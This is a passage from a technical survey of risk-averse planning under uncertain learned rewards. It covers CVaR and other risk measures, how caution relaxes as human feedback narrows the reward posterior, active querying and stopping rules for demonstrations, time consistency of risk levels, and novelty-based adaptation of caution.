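The methods give different results at −75 because they apply the target to different quantities. The CVaR score requires the average over the tail to reach −75, while robust satisficing requires only the expected return under the posterior to reach it, and then selects the route less exposed to errors in the posterior.

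An operator who asks for better performance may not realise that, with both methods, a more ambitious target reduces protection. Protection can also drop abruptly. The detour meets a target of −100 at every α, but for a target of −99 the best option is the edge route at α = 0.86. A target does not limit the loss either. The inner route, chosen for a target of −75, returns −325 under the worst hypothesis.

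A lenient target causes a different problem because it can leave options tied. When the target is −160, the edge route and the detour both meet it under every hypothesis, so both score 1, even though the edge route's expected return is 41 higher. *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) uses a related method, in which fragility likewise falls to zero once some decision meets the target in the worst case. The software therefore needs a tie-breaking rule, such as choosing the option with the highest expected return.

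Investors find it natural to set targets because they measure results in money. A learned reward has no such unit, so the operator would do better to set the target in terms of baseline regret. Copying the demonstrator already meets a target of zero, but asking for even a modest improvement can leave little room for caution. In the earlier example with two hypotheses about red and white cells, the shortcut beats the demonstrator by 16 under one hypothesis and does worse by 6 under the other. It meets a target of +2 only up to α = 0.21.

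### Which risk measures are reasonable

Some choices can be ruled out whatever the operator's tolerance. Majumdar and Pavone imagine a Robot Certification Agency that requires a robot's owner to deposit money against the costs the robot may cause. They propose six conditions for calculating the deposit:

- A robot that costs at least as much as another in every outcome needs at least as large a deposit.
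- Adding a fixed cost raises the deposit by that amount.
- Multiplying all costs by a constant multiplies the deposit by the same constant.
- Two robots together never need more than the sum of their separate deposits.
- If the costs of two robots always rise and fall together, the joint deposit equals that sum.
- Robots with the same distribution of costs need the same deposit.

CVaR meets all six conditions. The percentile criterion fails the fourth. Suppose each of two independent robots has a 4% chance of causing a loss of 100. At α = 0.95, the criterion requires no deposit for either robot alone, but a deposit of 100 for the two together, because the chance of at least one loss is 7.8%. The entropic risk measure fails the third condition, so its degree of caution depends on the units of the reward. This is awkward for a learned reward, whose scale is partly a convention.

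Adding a variance penalty to the mean meets only the second and last conditions. In Majumdar and Pavone's example, one controller has a cost of 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability, and another has a cost of 2, 2, 3 or 4 in the same four outcomes. The second controller's cost is never lower, yet it gets the better (lower) score, 3.44 against 3.75, because its cost varies less. The variance penalty for ensembles of reward models can likewise favour a response that no reward model rates above the alternative.

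The conditions also permit any weighted average of CVaRs at different levels. Expected return is CVaR at α = 0, so the combined objective with λ qualifies. Pure expected return and pure worst-case planning also qualify, so the conditions can't determine how cautious a robot should be.

Majumdar and Pavone also require that risk assessments be consistent over time, and plain CVaR does not meet this requirement. Suppose an operator with α = 1/3 requires a CVaR of at least 0. A plan leads with equal probability to one of two situations. In one, the return is −10, +10 or +10 with equal probability, and in the other it is always 0. Both situations have a CVaR of 0, so the operator would accept the plan after learning which one applies. Before learning this, the operator would reject the plan because its CVaR is −2.5. Majumdar and Pavone recommend applying the risk measure one step at a time, which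 removes the inconsistency, but they concede that the resulting number is harder to interpret.

### Who bears the tail

An operator's caution may not cover losses that fall on other people. Suppose a delivery company runs the robot, and the −500 is damage to a neighbour's property that the company doesn't have to pay for. Crossing the patch then earns the company +30 on average and never less than −40, so even at α = 1 it prefers crossing to a detour with a return of −100. Making the company more risk-averse doesn't change this, because its return leaves out the neighbour's loss. The neighbour's return leaves out the company's gains, so crossing brings them only losses, averaging 25, and they would refuse it at any α.

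The case for letting operators choose the risk level is strongest when they also bear the losses, as when someone sets how cautious a robot vacuum should be in their own home. They know what is on the floor, and a mistake damages their own property. If others bear the losses, the operator's local knowledge is still useful, but they have less incentive to use it.

Letting the people affected choose gives a say to those who would suffer the harm, and they may also know something about it that the operator doesn't. But they may veto a crossing that is worthwhile overall. In the example, crossing leaves the company 130 better off than the detour, so it could pay the neighbour well over 25 and both would gain on average. The parties would have to know each other in advance to make such an agreement, and a car company doesn't know which pedestrians its cars will encounter. Compensation is also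 a less convincing solution if the harm is an injury rather than property damage.

A regulator can act for people who can't be consulted individually. It also has reason to be more cautious than a single operator, because an error in a shared reward posterior affects a whole fleet at once. There is a precedent in finance, where the Basel Committee replaced VaR with CVaR in its 2014 guidelines on market risk. Majumdar and Pavone expect that regulators might one day require approved risk measures for autonomous cars and drones. Even with an approved measure, the risk level determines how much of the loss the victim bears. For the straight route, a deposit based on CVaR at α = 0.9 would be 270, just over half of a 500 loss. At α = 0.95, it would cover the whole loss.

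A rule that only required α to be at least 0.95 would be easy to evade. A company could comply and still set λ = 1, leave other people's losses out of the return, or use a posterior that omits the −500 hypothesis. The developer can spot a missing hypothesis more easily than most operators and could restrict the settings it offers. But it also profits from selling robots that perform well.

It would be more effective to limit the tail of other people's losses directly and leave other choices to the operator. In the linear program of Brown and colleagues, this takes one more CVaR constraint, on a return that counts only harm to others. At α = 0.9, this CVaR is −250 for the straight route, −150 for the inner route, −50 for the edge route and 0 for the detour. If the regulator required at least −50, a company that had to commit to one route could still choose the edge route or the detour, but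 not the straight or inner route.

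## Does caution relax by itself as human feedback accumulates?

With α and λ unchanged, the agent becomes less cautious as feedback narrows the reward posterior, because the amount that a tail criterion subtracts from the mean depends on the posterior's spread. An operator who sets α once, or a regulator who writes it into a rule, therefore does not fix how cautiously the agent will behave. How quickly caution relaxes depends on the criterion and the feedback, and for some parts of a task it never does.

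### A fixed α and a narrowing posterior

Suppose a robot chooses between a safe option worth 0 and an uncertain one. Before any feedback, the uncertain option's value has a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10. A person then answers questions about it, and each answer equals the true value plus normally distributed noise, also with a standard deviation of 10. Each answer carries as much information as the prior, so after n answers the posterior standard deviation is 10/√(1 + n).

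Holding the posterior mean at 5 isolates the effect of the spread. By the formula for normal posteriors, the CVaR of the uncertain option after n answers is 5 − 10c/√(1 + n), where c is φ(z)/(1 − α). An agent that considers only the tail switches to the uncertain option when this CVaR rises above 0, which requires 1 + n > 4c². At α = 0.95, c is 2.06 and the agent switches after 17 answers. At α = 0.99, c is 2.67 and it switches after 28. The table gives the number of answers for other settings.

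| Criterion | α = 0.80 | α = 0.90 | α = 0.95 | α = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR, mean of 5 | 7 | 12 | 17 | 28 |
| CVaR, mean of 2.5 | 31 | 49 | 68 | 113 |
| CVaR with λ = 0.5, mean of 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Percentile, mean of 5 | 2 | 6 | 10 | 21 |

Halving the option's advantage roughly quadruples the number of answers needed. Doubling the noise does the same, raising the number from 17 to 65. An agent can therefore relax quickly about clear improvements and stay cautious for a long time about marginal ones.

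In practice the mean moves too. If the prior mean is 0 and the true value is 5, the posterior mean drifts from 0 towards 5 with some scatter. At α = 0.95, the chance that the agent prefers the uncertain option is 13% after 5 answers, 50% after 18 and 93% after 50. If the uncertain option is worse than the safe one, the mean will tend to settle below 0, and the agent will keep rejecting the uncertain option however narrow the posterior becomes.

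Caution can relax faster when the posterior consists of a few separate hypotheses. In the grey patch example, suppose each answer a person gives is three times as probable under each of the four milder hypotheses as under the −500 one. Two such answers reduce the probability of −500 from 5% to 0.6%. The CVaR of crossing at α = 0.95 then rises from −500 to −93, which is better than the detour's −100, so the robot crosses. At α = 0.99, the robot needs four answers before it crosses. Each answer divides the odds of the worst hypothesis by three, whereas the standard deviation in the normal example falls only with the square root of the number of answers.

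### How fast the penalty shrinks in general

In 2015, Zhou and Xie introduced Bayesian risk optimization, which applies a risk measure to a posterior. Wu, Zhu and Zhou (2016), in *A Bayesian Risk Approach to Data-driven Stochastic Optimization*, worked out how it behaves as data accumulate. They wanted a middle ground between ignoring uncertainty about a probability distribution and planning for the worst distribution in a set.

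Let H(θ) be the expected return of a fixed decision when an unknown parameter has the value θ, and let θ* be the true value. Wu and colleagues write their results for costs. For returns, their theorem on CVaR states that, as the number of observations n grows, the distribution of

√n · (CVaR_α[H(θ)] − H(θ*))

approaches a normal distribution with mean −σ · φ(z)/(1 − α) and standard deviation σ. The constant σ depends on how strongly the return varies with θ and how much each observation reveals about θ. The cautious score therefore lies below the true return by about σ · φ(z)/((1 − α)√n) on average. The posterior doesn't have to be normal at the start, because under the theorem's conditions it becomes approximately normal as data accumulate.

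The theorem also links α to how often the cautious score exceeds the true return. This happens only if the random error is more than φ(z)/(1 − α) standard deviations, which has a probability of 2.0% at α = 0.95, compared with 5% for the percentile criterion. If many people each taught their own robot, about these shares of the robots would overrate a given option under each criterion. The figures don't apply to a fleet that shares one posterior.

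A variance penalty relaxes faster than a CVaR penalty. Wu and colleagues show that it goes to zero as n grows, even when multiplied by √n, because the variance shrinks in proportion to 1/n. In the example with the safe option, a variance penalty with k = 0.206 starts at the same size as the CVaR penalty at α = 0.95, but the agent switches after 4 answers instead of 17. When language models are trained with an ensemble of reward models, the penalty is usually on the variance. A developer who tunes k with little preference data may therefore find that the penalty has almost no effect once there is more data, provided that the ensemble's disagreement shrinks as a posterior variance would.

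At the other extreme, caution at α = 1 may never relax. If the posterior keeps some density on every parameter value in a bounded set, the worst value stays in the set however improbable it becomes. Wu and colleagues point out that the percentile criterion at 100% is then ordinary worst-case planning. A designer who plans for the worst of a finite sample, such as 20 draws, won't see this, because the samples move closer together as feedback accumulates and the plan becomes less cautious.

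The theorem concerns the exact posterior, and *On the Statistical Consistency of Risk-Sensitive Bayesian Decision-Making* (2019) remarks that Wu and colleagues assume the risk under this posterior can be computed. Estimating the risk from samples adds an error, but for approximately normal posteriors this error is proportional to the standard deviation, so it shrinks along with the penalty.

### Agents that act over many steps

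Wang and Zhou extend the result to sequential decisions in *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Their agent knows the rewards but has to estimate the probabilities of moving from one situation to another, and it applies CVaR at every step. For a fixed policy with N observed transitions, their first theorem implies that the cautious value is approximately

true value − [φ(z)/(1 − α)] · γ(I − γP)⁻¹σ / √N

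plus a random error that also shrinks as 1/√N. Here P contains the true transition probabilities under the policy, I is the identity matrix, and σ has one entry per situation. An entry is large if the next situation could be much better or worse, or if few of the observations come from that situation. The matrix (I − γP)⁻¹ adds up these entries over all future visits. If every entry is the same and γ is 0.95, the total penalty is 19 times σ · φ(z)/((1 − α)√N).

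(The paper also restates the theorem in an equation that subtracts a term that is already negative. As printed, that equation would put the cautious value above the true one, contrary to the theorem and the accompanying text.)

The theorem applies only in part to reward posteriors, because its unknowns are transition probabilities and its agent is pessimistic afresh at each step, as if a different model could be true each time. With a reward posterior, one reward function is true throughout, and Brown and colleagues apply CVaR once to the whole return. Suppose a robot takes 16 steps, each on a different kind of floor, and the floors' rewards are independent with a standard deviation of 1. The total has a standard deviation of 4, so a single CVaR subtracts 4c, while CVaR at every step subtracts 16c. If all 16 steps are on the same kind of floor, both methods subtract 16c. Stepwise CVaR is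 therefore needlessly severe when the risks are spread over many unrelated features.

The theorem of Wu and colleagues is a better starting point for reward learning. If the return is w · f, where w contains the reward weights and f the policy's feature counts, inserting this into their formula gives a penalty of about

[φ(z)/(1 − α)] · √(fᵀ J⁻¹ f / n)

J is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how much one piece of feedback reveals about each weight and combination of weights. With baseline regret, f − f_E replaces f. The penalty on a policy therefore shrinks only if the feedback reveals something about the features that distinguish that policy's return.

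This version is valid only under several conditions. The pieces of feedback must be independent draws from the same distribution, which is a reasonable assumption for comparisons of randomly chosen pairs but not for successive steps of one demonstration. The model of human behaviour must be correct for some reward function that the prior does not rule out, since a posterior can also narrow around a wrong reward. Different weights must produce different distributions of feedback, and J must be invertible. If the weights are normalised, one of them is redundant, and the designer must drop it to make J invertible. Wang and Zhou solved the same problem this way for transition probabilities, which sum to 1.

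### Feedback that never touches a feature

In the Reacher task of Javed and colleagues, J is not invertible for a more serious reason. After the five comparisons, every sampled reward function gave the target a strongly positive weight, but the weight for the red region, which no demonstration had entered, still ranged from −1 to +1.

More comparisons of this sort would not have helped. In the usual model, a person prefers trajectory A to trajectory B with probability

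1 / (1 + exp(−β · w · (f_A − f_B)))

If neither trajectory enters the region, that feature's count is zero in both, and the region's weight disappears from the expression. The probability of the answer is then the same whatever the weight is, so Bayes' theorem leaves the prior for that weight as it was. (Normalising the weights creates an indirect link, because a large weight on one feature leaves less for the others.)

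In the earlier example of the robot with a safe option, suppose the uncertain option also involves a feature that none of the answers address, which adds an independent standard deviation of 2. The total standard deviation is now √(100/(1 + n) + 4), which can't fall below 2. With a mean of 5, the robot switches after 53 answers at α = 0.95, compared with 17 before. At α = 0.99 it never switches, because that would require a standard deviation below 1.88. In the first example, the same small increase in α delayed the switch by only 11 answers.

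Designers often want this persistence. A thousand demonstrations elsewhere would have given the Reacher agent no reason to enter the red region. Likewise, after a year of praise for cleaning tiles, a robot vacuum should still be careful on an unfamiliar surface such as carpet. The danger is that an operator might see the robot become more confident on tiles and assume it has learned about carpet, or might raise λ to stop a hesitation that one question would have resolved.

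Features that always occur together cause a less obvious version of the problem. If every carpeted room in the demonstrations is also dimly lit, the robot can learn the sum of the two weights from the feedback but not how to divide it. If the weights have independent priors with a standard deviation of 10, knowing the sum perfectly still leaves each weight with a standard deviation of 7.1. The robot becomes less cautious about dim carpeted rooms but stays cautious about bright carpeted ones.

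### What demonstrations cannot identify

Even demonstrations that cover every situation may leave the reward undetermined, because infinitely many reward functions explain any optimal policy (Brown, Cui and Niekum, 2019, *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). Some of this ambiguity, such as the scale of the reward, doesn't affect which policy is best. But the scale does affect the size of the losses that CVaR averages, so unless the designer fixes it, no amount of feedback will shrink the tail of the loss distribution.

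Other ambiguity affects decisions in new situations. Suppose a person repeatedly takes a detour with a penalty of 4 to avoid a red cell. The penalty for red is 5, 50 or 500, with prior probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. With β = 1, the probability of taking the detour is 0.73 if the penalty for red is 5 and almost 1 if it is 50 or 500. Ten demonstrations lower the probability that it is 5 from 0.9 to 0.28 and raise the probabilities of 50 and 500 to 0.36 each. Further demonstrations leave 50 and 500 equally probable, because the person would behave almost identically under both.

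In this example, feedback makes the agent more cautious. At α = 0.9, the CVaR of crossing a red cell falls from −275 before the demonstrations to −500 after them. The change is reasonable because the person's behaviour is evidence that red is bad, but it shows that more feedback doesn't necessarily make an agent bolder. To distinguish a penalty of 50 from one of 500, someone would have to demonstrate a harder choice, such as one where the detour carries a penalty of 100, and a person who avoids red at every opportunity never has to make that choice.

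Measuring regret instead of return partly solves this problem. A policy's regret under a reward hypothesis is the best achievable return under that hypothesis minus the policy's own return. Where the detour lowers return by only 4, avoiding red is best whether the penalty is 50 or 500, so its regret is zero under both. The remaining uncertainty about the reward no longer affects that decision.

### When the agent avoids what it needs to learn about

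If feedback comes only from what the agent does, caution can block the feedback that would reduce it. In the example with the safe option, the agent starts by rejecting the uncertain option, so a person who comments only on its behaviour never comments on that option. The agent therefore gets no relevant answers and has no reason to change its choice.

Wang and Zhou address this by sampling from the posterior. In one version of their problem, the only unknown is the reward for each of several actions. At each round their algorithm draws about 1/(1 − α) samples of each action's value, computes the CVaR of the samples and takes the action with the highest result. At α = 0 this is Thompson sampling, a standard method that draws one sample per action. Because the samples vary, an uncertain action sometimes has the highest CVaR, so the agent takes it and learns about its reward. Wang and Zhou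 prove that the total loss after T rounds, relative to the cautious choice under the current posterior, grows no faster than √T · ln T, so the average loss per round tends to zero. The bound requires α of at least 0.5 and grows roughly as 1/(1 − α).

The agent may still wait a long time before trying the uncertain option. With a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 10, one sample is positive with probability 0.69, so Thompson sampling tries the option in 69% of rounds. At α = 0.8, the agent draws five samples and tries the option only if all five are positive, which happens in 16% of rounds. At α = 0.95, it draws 20, and the share falls to 0.06%, or about one round in 1,600. Learning by trial also exposes the agent to the risk it is supposed to avoid. Asking a person who knows the answer gives the same information without that risk.

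### Asking where the possible loss is largest

Brown, Cui and Niekum's method, ActiveVaR, uses the tail of the regret distribution to choose which demonstrations to request. The robot draws samples from the reward posterior and finds the best policy for the most probable reward function. For each possible starting situation, it computes the policy's regret under each sample and takes the α-quantile, usually with α = 0.95. It then asks for a demonstration in the situation where this quantile is highest, updates the posterior and repeats. It stops when the highest quantile falls below a threshold ε.

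On a small grid with four colours, ActiveVaR and an older method, which asks where the right action is most uncertain, both ask about the same cell in the bottom right corner after one demonstration. The older method then asks about another cell beside a blue one, but the answer can't improve the policy there because blue is unavoidable from all the cells on the right. ActiveVaR instead asks about a cell beside a yellow one, where acting on a wrong belief would lose a lot of reward. In the red-cell example, ActiveVaR would have no reason to ask about a detour of 4 once crossing was clearly worse, but it could ask about a detour of 100.

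The benefit is larger when informative situations are rarer. In a task designed with a barrier, bringing the worst-case loss below 0.01 took 3.45 times as many demonstrations with random questions as with ActiveVaR. In grids where every cell had 48 informative features, ActiveVaR had a small advantage over random questions when the robot asked people to mark the good and bad parts of a trajectory. The robot learned more per question with ARC, a method that maximises the expected information from each answer, than with ActiveVaR. But ARC took 866 seconds to choose a question, compared with 0.01 seconds for ActiveVaR.

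Brown, Cui and Niekum also tested the method on setting a table. The robot had to learn, for example, that a vase belongs in the centre or a spoon in a bowl, when other objects on the table could also have explained the placement. It generated 50 random arrangements and asked about the one with the largest 95th percentile of placement error. Over 100 trials with simulated answers, the robot made smaller errors this way than when it asked about random arrangements. The percentile also stayed above the actual worst error and came closer to it with each demonstration.

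### Deciding when there is enough feedback

A threshold on regret can tell the person when to stop teaching. Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed this into a stopping rule for the whole task. They divide the regret by the gap between the best policy and a policy that acts at random:

normalised regret = (V_best − V_robot) / (V_best − V_random)

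Each V is an expected return under the same reward hypothesis. The result is 0 for the best policy and 1 for the random one, and it doesn't change if the reward is rescaled or a constant is added to it. Brown, Cui and Niekum earlier suggested dividing by V_best alone, but then adding a constant does change the result. If the best policy earns 10 and the robot earns 9, the loss is 10%, but adding 90 to both returns makes it 1%.

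The robot stops asking when the α-percentile of normalised regret is at most ε. To allow for sampling error, it uses an upper confidence bound on that percentile, taken from a sample with slightly higher regret. With 2,000 samples and α = 0.95, it uses roughly the 85th-highest regret instead of the 100th. A 95% confidence bound needs at least 59 independent samples at α = 0.95 and 299 at α = 0.99, because with fewer, even the highest sampled regret has more than a 5% chance of being below the true percentile. The 20 samples that Javed and colleagues kept for TrashBot would not be enough.

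Trinh and colleagues tested the regret rule at α = 0.95 in four simulated tasks and compared it with two simpler rules. One stops when the policy has not changed for several demonstrations, and the other stops when the policy correctly predicts demonstrations the robot has held back. In the two tasks with discrete situations, the regret rule almost always stopped when the true regret was below the threshold, and it needed at least 25% fewer demonstrations than the rule based on held-back demonstrations. The rule based on an unchanged policy needed even fewer, but it was wrong much more often because several similar demonstrations can leave a bad policy unchanged. Choosing the questions by regret, as ActiveVaR does, reduced the number of demonstrations by a further 13%.

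Two older bounds that do not use a posterior would have required 1.6 million and 3.7 million demonstrations for a normalised regret of 0.1. In a simple five-by-five grid, the posterior-based bound came close to zero after five or six demonstrations.

Eleven people then taught simulated agents in two of the tasks, with ε set to 0.3.

| | Regret rule | Unchanged policy | Held-back demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
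| Grid: share of situations demonstrated | 22% | 45% | 64% |
| Grid: user rating out of 5 | 4.31 | 3.47 | 4.00 |
| Driving: share of situations demonstrated | 25% | 69% | 60% |
| Driving: user rating out of 5 | 4.15 | 3.00 | 4.00 |

The savings in demonstrations were statistically significant, but the differences in ratings were not. The regret rule needed over 60% fewer demonstrations from people than it had from the simulated teacher, which picked situations at random. Trinh and colleagues suggest that people chose more informative ones. Of people's demonstrations, 14% were suboptimal in the grid and 8% in driving. In a separate simulation, the rule stopped too early less than 5% of the time as long as fewer than about 20% of the demonstrations were suboptimal.

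Because the rule uses a percentile, it ignores how bad the outcomes beyond that percentile are. Suppose the −500 hypothesis at the grey patch had a probability of 3% instead of 5%, and the alternative was the detour with a return of −100. Crossing would have zero regret under every other hypothesis, so its percentile of regret at α = 0.95 would be zero. The robot would conclude that it needed no feedback, even though crossing might turn out 400 worse than the detour. The CVaR of the regret is 240, so under a rule based on CVaR the robot would keep asking unless ε was very lenient. Replacing the percentile with CVaR takes no additional samples of the reward, though the confidence bound would need a different derivation.

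Trinh and colleagues also propose a rule for robots that already have a safe policy. The robot stops when it is confident of improving on that policy by a given percentage. As printed, their formula divides the improvement by the old policy's return, which gives the wrong sign if that return is negative, so an improvement from −100 to −50 comes out as −50%. A designer whose rewards are mostly negative should divide by the absolute value or use the normalised regret.

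Any of these rules can stop too early if the designer evaluates regret only in the training environment. In the Reacher training environment, the red region was never near the target, so a policy could have had almost no regret regardless of the region's weight. The robot would have reported that it had enough demonstrations, then encountered the region between its arm and the target after deployment. Computing regret in environments that resemble deployment would have shown that the region's weight was still uncertain, because the best path goes through the region under some sampled weights and avoids it under others. The designer has to anticipate such environments and include the region as a feature, since the robot can't ask about a difference that its features don't represent.

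## When should the risk level itself be changed?

An agent with fixed settings already becomes less cautious as feedback narrows the posterior. If the designer also lowers α or raises λ as feedback accumulates, the agent becomes less cautious for a second reason, because it is more tolerant of the remaining uncertainty.

### Relaxing caution twice

In the earlier example, a robot chose between a safe option worth 0 and an uncertain one with a posterior mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 10/√(1 + n) after n answers. Suppose the designer thinks less uncertainty calls for less caution, and lowers α so that the CVaR multiplier shrinks in proportion to the standard deviation. The table compares this rule with a fixed α. The robot takes the uncertain option when that option's score is positive.

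| Answers | Probability that the uncertain option is worse | Score at fixed α = 0.95 | Lowered α | Score at lowered α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | −15.6 | 0.95 | −15.6 |
| 4 | 13% | −4.2 | 0.58 | +0.9 |
| 8 | 7% | −1.9 | 0.43 | +2.7 |
| 17 | 2% | +0.1 | 0.29 | +3.9 |

With α fixed at 0.95, the robot switches to the uncertain option only when the probability that this option is worse has fallen below 2%, however many answers it has received. Under the second rule, the robot switches after 4 answers, when that probability is still 13%.

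A variance penalty has the same effect without anyone changing a setting. The penalty k · σ² is σ multiplied by a weight of k · σ, and this weight shrinks as the posterior narrows.

A change in the stakes can be a reason to lower α if the return doesn't capture it, such as when an operator moves a robot from a hospital ward to an empty warehouse. A narrower posterior is not a reason to lower α, because CVaR already takes it into account.

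A designer can also lower α if it originally included a margin for distrust of the posterior, and the posterior later predicts held-out human judgements as well as it should in situations like those the robot will face. For example, a designer who wants the protection of α = 0.95 but suspects that the true uncertainty is 1.5 times the posterior's needs a multiplier of 3.09 instead of 2.06, which means an α of about 0.997. If the posterior then predicts well enough, the designer can return to 0.95. Feedback that narrows the posterior without testing its predictions does not justify this change.

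### What a plan made in advance implies

An agent that wants to keep to its original CVaR plan has to raise α after good news and lower it after bad news, though the opposite may seem natural.

Suppose the robot at the grey patch can ask a person whether the −500 hypothesis is true before it chooses a route, and the person always knows. At α = 0.9, the worst 10% of the posterior consists of the −500 and −40 hypotheses, with 5% each. The person will confirm the −500 hypothesis with probability 0.05, and that whole branch lies in the tail. Under the original plan, the robot therefore values the branch at its plain average, or α = 0. The person will rule the hypothesis out with probability 0.95, and the other 0.05 of the tail makes up 5.3% of that branch, so the robot values it at α = 0.947.

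Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, build a planning method on a general form of this rule, which they take from Pflug and Pichler. The agent keeps track of its tail fraction and updates it after every outcome:

new tail fraction = old tail fraction × ξ(outcome)

Here ξ is the factor by which an adversary would multiply the outcome's probability to hurt the agent. The factors must average 1, and none can exceed 1 divided by the old tail fraction. In the example, bad news has a ξ of 10 and raises the tail fraction from 0.1 to 1, while good news has a ξ of 0.526 and lowers it to 0.053. Rigter and colleagues apply the same update to an agent that is still learning how its environment works, so an outcome can change the agent's beliefs as well as its situation.

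Most designers would instead recompute the policy at the same α after each update. Suppose the detour has a penalty of 30 and λ is 0. Under the original plan, the robot takes the detour after good news, because −30 is better than the −40 that crossing averages over the worst 5.3% of the branch. A robot that recomputes at α = 0.9 crosses, because crossing averages −21 over the worst 10% of the branch. Seen from the start, taking the detour after either answer has a CVaR of −30. Crossing after good news has a CVaR of −35, because the worst 10% then consists of the −30 that follows bad news and the −40 that remains possible after good news. By recomputing, the robot abandons its plan and does worse by the criterion it started with.

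Recomputing can also make an agent more cautious after bad news than it had planned to be. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) gives an example in which an agent receives 2 with probability 0.9 and otherwise reaches a second choice, between a sure 0 and a gamble that pays 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 with probability 0.1. At the start, with α = 0.9, the second choice makes up the entire tail (the worst 10% of outcomes), so the agent plans to take the gamble, which averages 0.7. If it reaches the second choice and applies α = 0.9 again, it values the gamble at −2 and takes the sure 0.

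These reversals also make the CVaR computed at the start unreliable. In an example from *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Equal Risk Pricing and Hedging* (2021), an option seller plans a hedge with CVaR and later departs from the plan, and the original calculation understates the capital needed by 6%.

An agent can keep α fixed and still be consistent if it applies CVaR one step at a time, as Majumdar and Pavone recommend. For the grey patch with a detour of 30, the branches are worth −30 and −21, and the CVaR of those two values gives a nested score of −25.5. The robot plans from the start to cross after good news, and does so. However, this nested criterion is a different objective from the original one, and its score of −25.5 is not the average return over the worst 10% of the possible outcomes.

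Nesting is milder than ordinary CVaR in this example, where crossing after good news scored −35. It is often much harsher, as with the robot that crossed 16 kinds of floor. In another of Gagne and Dayan's examples, a nested agent at α = 0.9 accepts a guaranteed loss of 4 to avoid an extremely small chance of losing 5.

### Computing the plan, and whether to keep to it

The risk levels that keep an agent to its original plan are hard to find in larger problems. *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice* (2021) explains that they can differ at every step and depend on everything that has happened so far. *Insights on Time-consistent Deep Hedging under Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures* (2026) says Godin showed that such a sequence exists under technical conditions, but does not use one because it is not trivial to derive.

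Chow and colleagues proposed computing the plan by dynamic programming, with the tail fraction as part of the situation. This method can fail, as a counterexample from *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows. There it chooses an action with a predicted CVaR of 100, when the true value is 0 and a better action is available. The error arises because the recursion finds the best continuation for each tail fraction the adversary might assign. This effectively lets the agent respond to the adversary's choice, but a real agent must commit to one policy before the adversary chooses. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) confirms that the running tail fraction is enough to evaluate a given policy but not always to find the best one. Rigter and colleagues build on the same recursion, so a designer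 who uses either method should simulate the resulting policy and compute its CVaR directly.

Brown and colleagues' linear program for uncertain rewards is an exact alternative if the robot will receive one of only a few possible answers before it acts. The designer gives the program a separate set of visit frequencies for each answer. The return under a hypothesis is the average of the returns for each answer, weighted by the answers' probabilities under that hypothesis, and is still linear in the frequencies. One yes-or-no question doubles the number of frequency variables, and ten multiply it by 1,024.

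Even if the plan can be computed, keeping to it is hard to defend in some cases. A robot would become risk-neutral just after learning that it was probably in a dangerous situation, because the original calculation still counts the better situations that did not occur. Someone who might now be harmed has little reason to care about those situations. The advantage of keeping to the plan is that the CVaR the operator approved remains correct.

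Nobody can list in advance all the feedback an agent will receive over years of deployment, so recomputing at a fixed α is the more realistic choice. The designer should then report the CVaR of the agent that recomputes. To estimate it, the designer can sample reward functions from the posterior, treat each in turn as the true one, simulate people's answers under it, and let the agent update and recompute as it would after deployment. In the example, the designer would report −35 to the operator instead of −30, which the robot will not achieve.

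### Raising caution in unfamiliar situations

Some methods change α according to how familiar the agent's surroundings are. In *Automatic Risk Adaptation in Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Schubert, Rosenhahn and colleagues argue that no fixed α suits every situation. They first tested this on a small grid where wind can turn the agent towards lava. They computed action values for a light south wind and tried about ten values of α in each of four winds, with 100 episodes per value. Their α is the tail fraction, so the table shows converted values.

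| Wind | Best α | Failures at best α | Average over all α | Failures at worst α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light south | all tied | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Strong south | 0.5 | 4% | 5% | 7% |
| Light north | 0.9 | 22% | 27% | 33% |
| Light east | 0.1 | 34% | 44% | 49% |

(The paper's text assigns the best values for north and east the other way round.)

This is weak evidence that the best α varies. If the true failure rate in the north wind were 27% at every α, the rates measured in ten sets of 100 episodes would typically range from about 20% to 34% by chance. The observed range is no wider than that, and the same is roughly true of the other winds.

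Their experiments with simulated robots provide better evidence. In each episode, the researchers changed the robot's mass and the friction of its feet by up to 20%. A fixed α of 0.75 worked better than 0.25 for a four-legged "ant", but worse for a one-legged hopper.

To adapt α automatically, Schubert and colleagues measure novelty with two neural networks. The first has random weights that never change, and the second learns to reproduce its output in the situations that the agent visits. The second network's error u is small in familiar situations and large in new ones. After dividing u by its running average, they set

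α = 1 − exp(−u)

When the error is zero, the agent plans for the mean. α rises to 0.63 at the average error (u = 1) and to 0.95 at three times the average.

The adaptive agent earned a return at least 14% higher than the others with the ant and about the same as the best fixed α with the hopper. On a two-legged robot crossing difficult ground, it fell a quarter as often as a risk-neutral agent and a seventh as often as agents with a fixed α, although two of the fixed-α agents earned a higher return. In an easier walking task, it earned 23% more than an agent at α = 0.75 but less than the risk-neutral one.

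The designer no longer chooses α but has to choose the formula that converts novelty into α. When Schubert and colleagues replaced the exponential formula with a linear or quadratic one, the ant hardly improved after the first 200,000 training steps. The designer also has to decide whether the running average keeps updating after deployment. If it does and everything is unfamiliar, the average error will rise, and the agent will become bolder without having learned anything about what people want.

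These experiments had a known reward, and novelty is a poor guide to uncertainty about the reward. If an unfamiliar floor pattern is one of the features in the reward posterior, its weight is uncertain and CVaR already makes the robot careful. Raising α as well would count the same uncertainty twice. If the pattern is not among the features, it doesn't affect the reward under any hypothesis, so no value of α will make the robot avoid it. A novelty detector is more useful here, but the robot should respond by stopping or asking a person rather than by raising α.

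Novelty is highest early in training, so this method generally starts cautious and becomes less so. In *Curiosity & Entropy Driven Unsupervised RL in Multiple Environments*, Dewan, LaLena and colleagues (2024) tried schedules in both directions and got their best results by raising α over time. But they were training agents to explore without any reward, and the schedule brought no significant gain on the main numerical measure in their grid world.

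### Adjusting caution after observed failures

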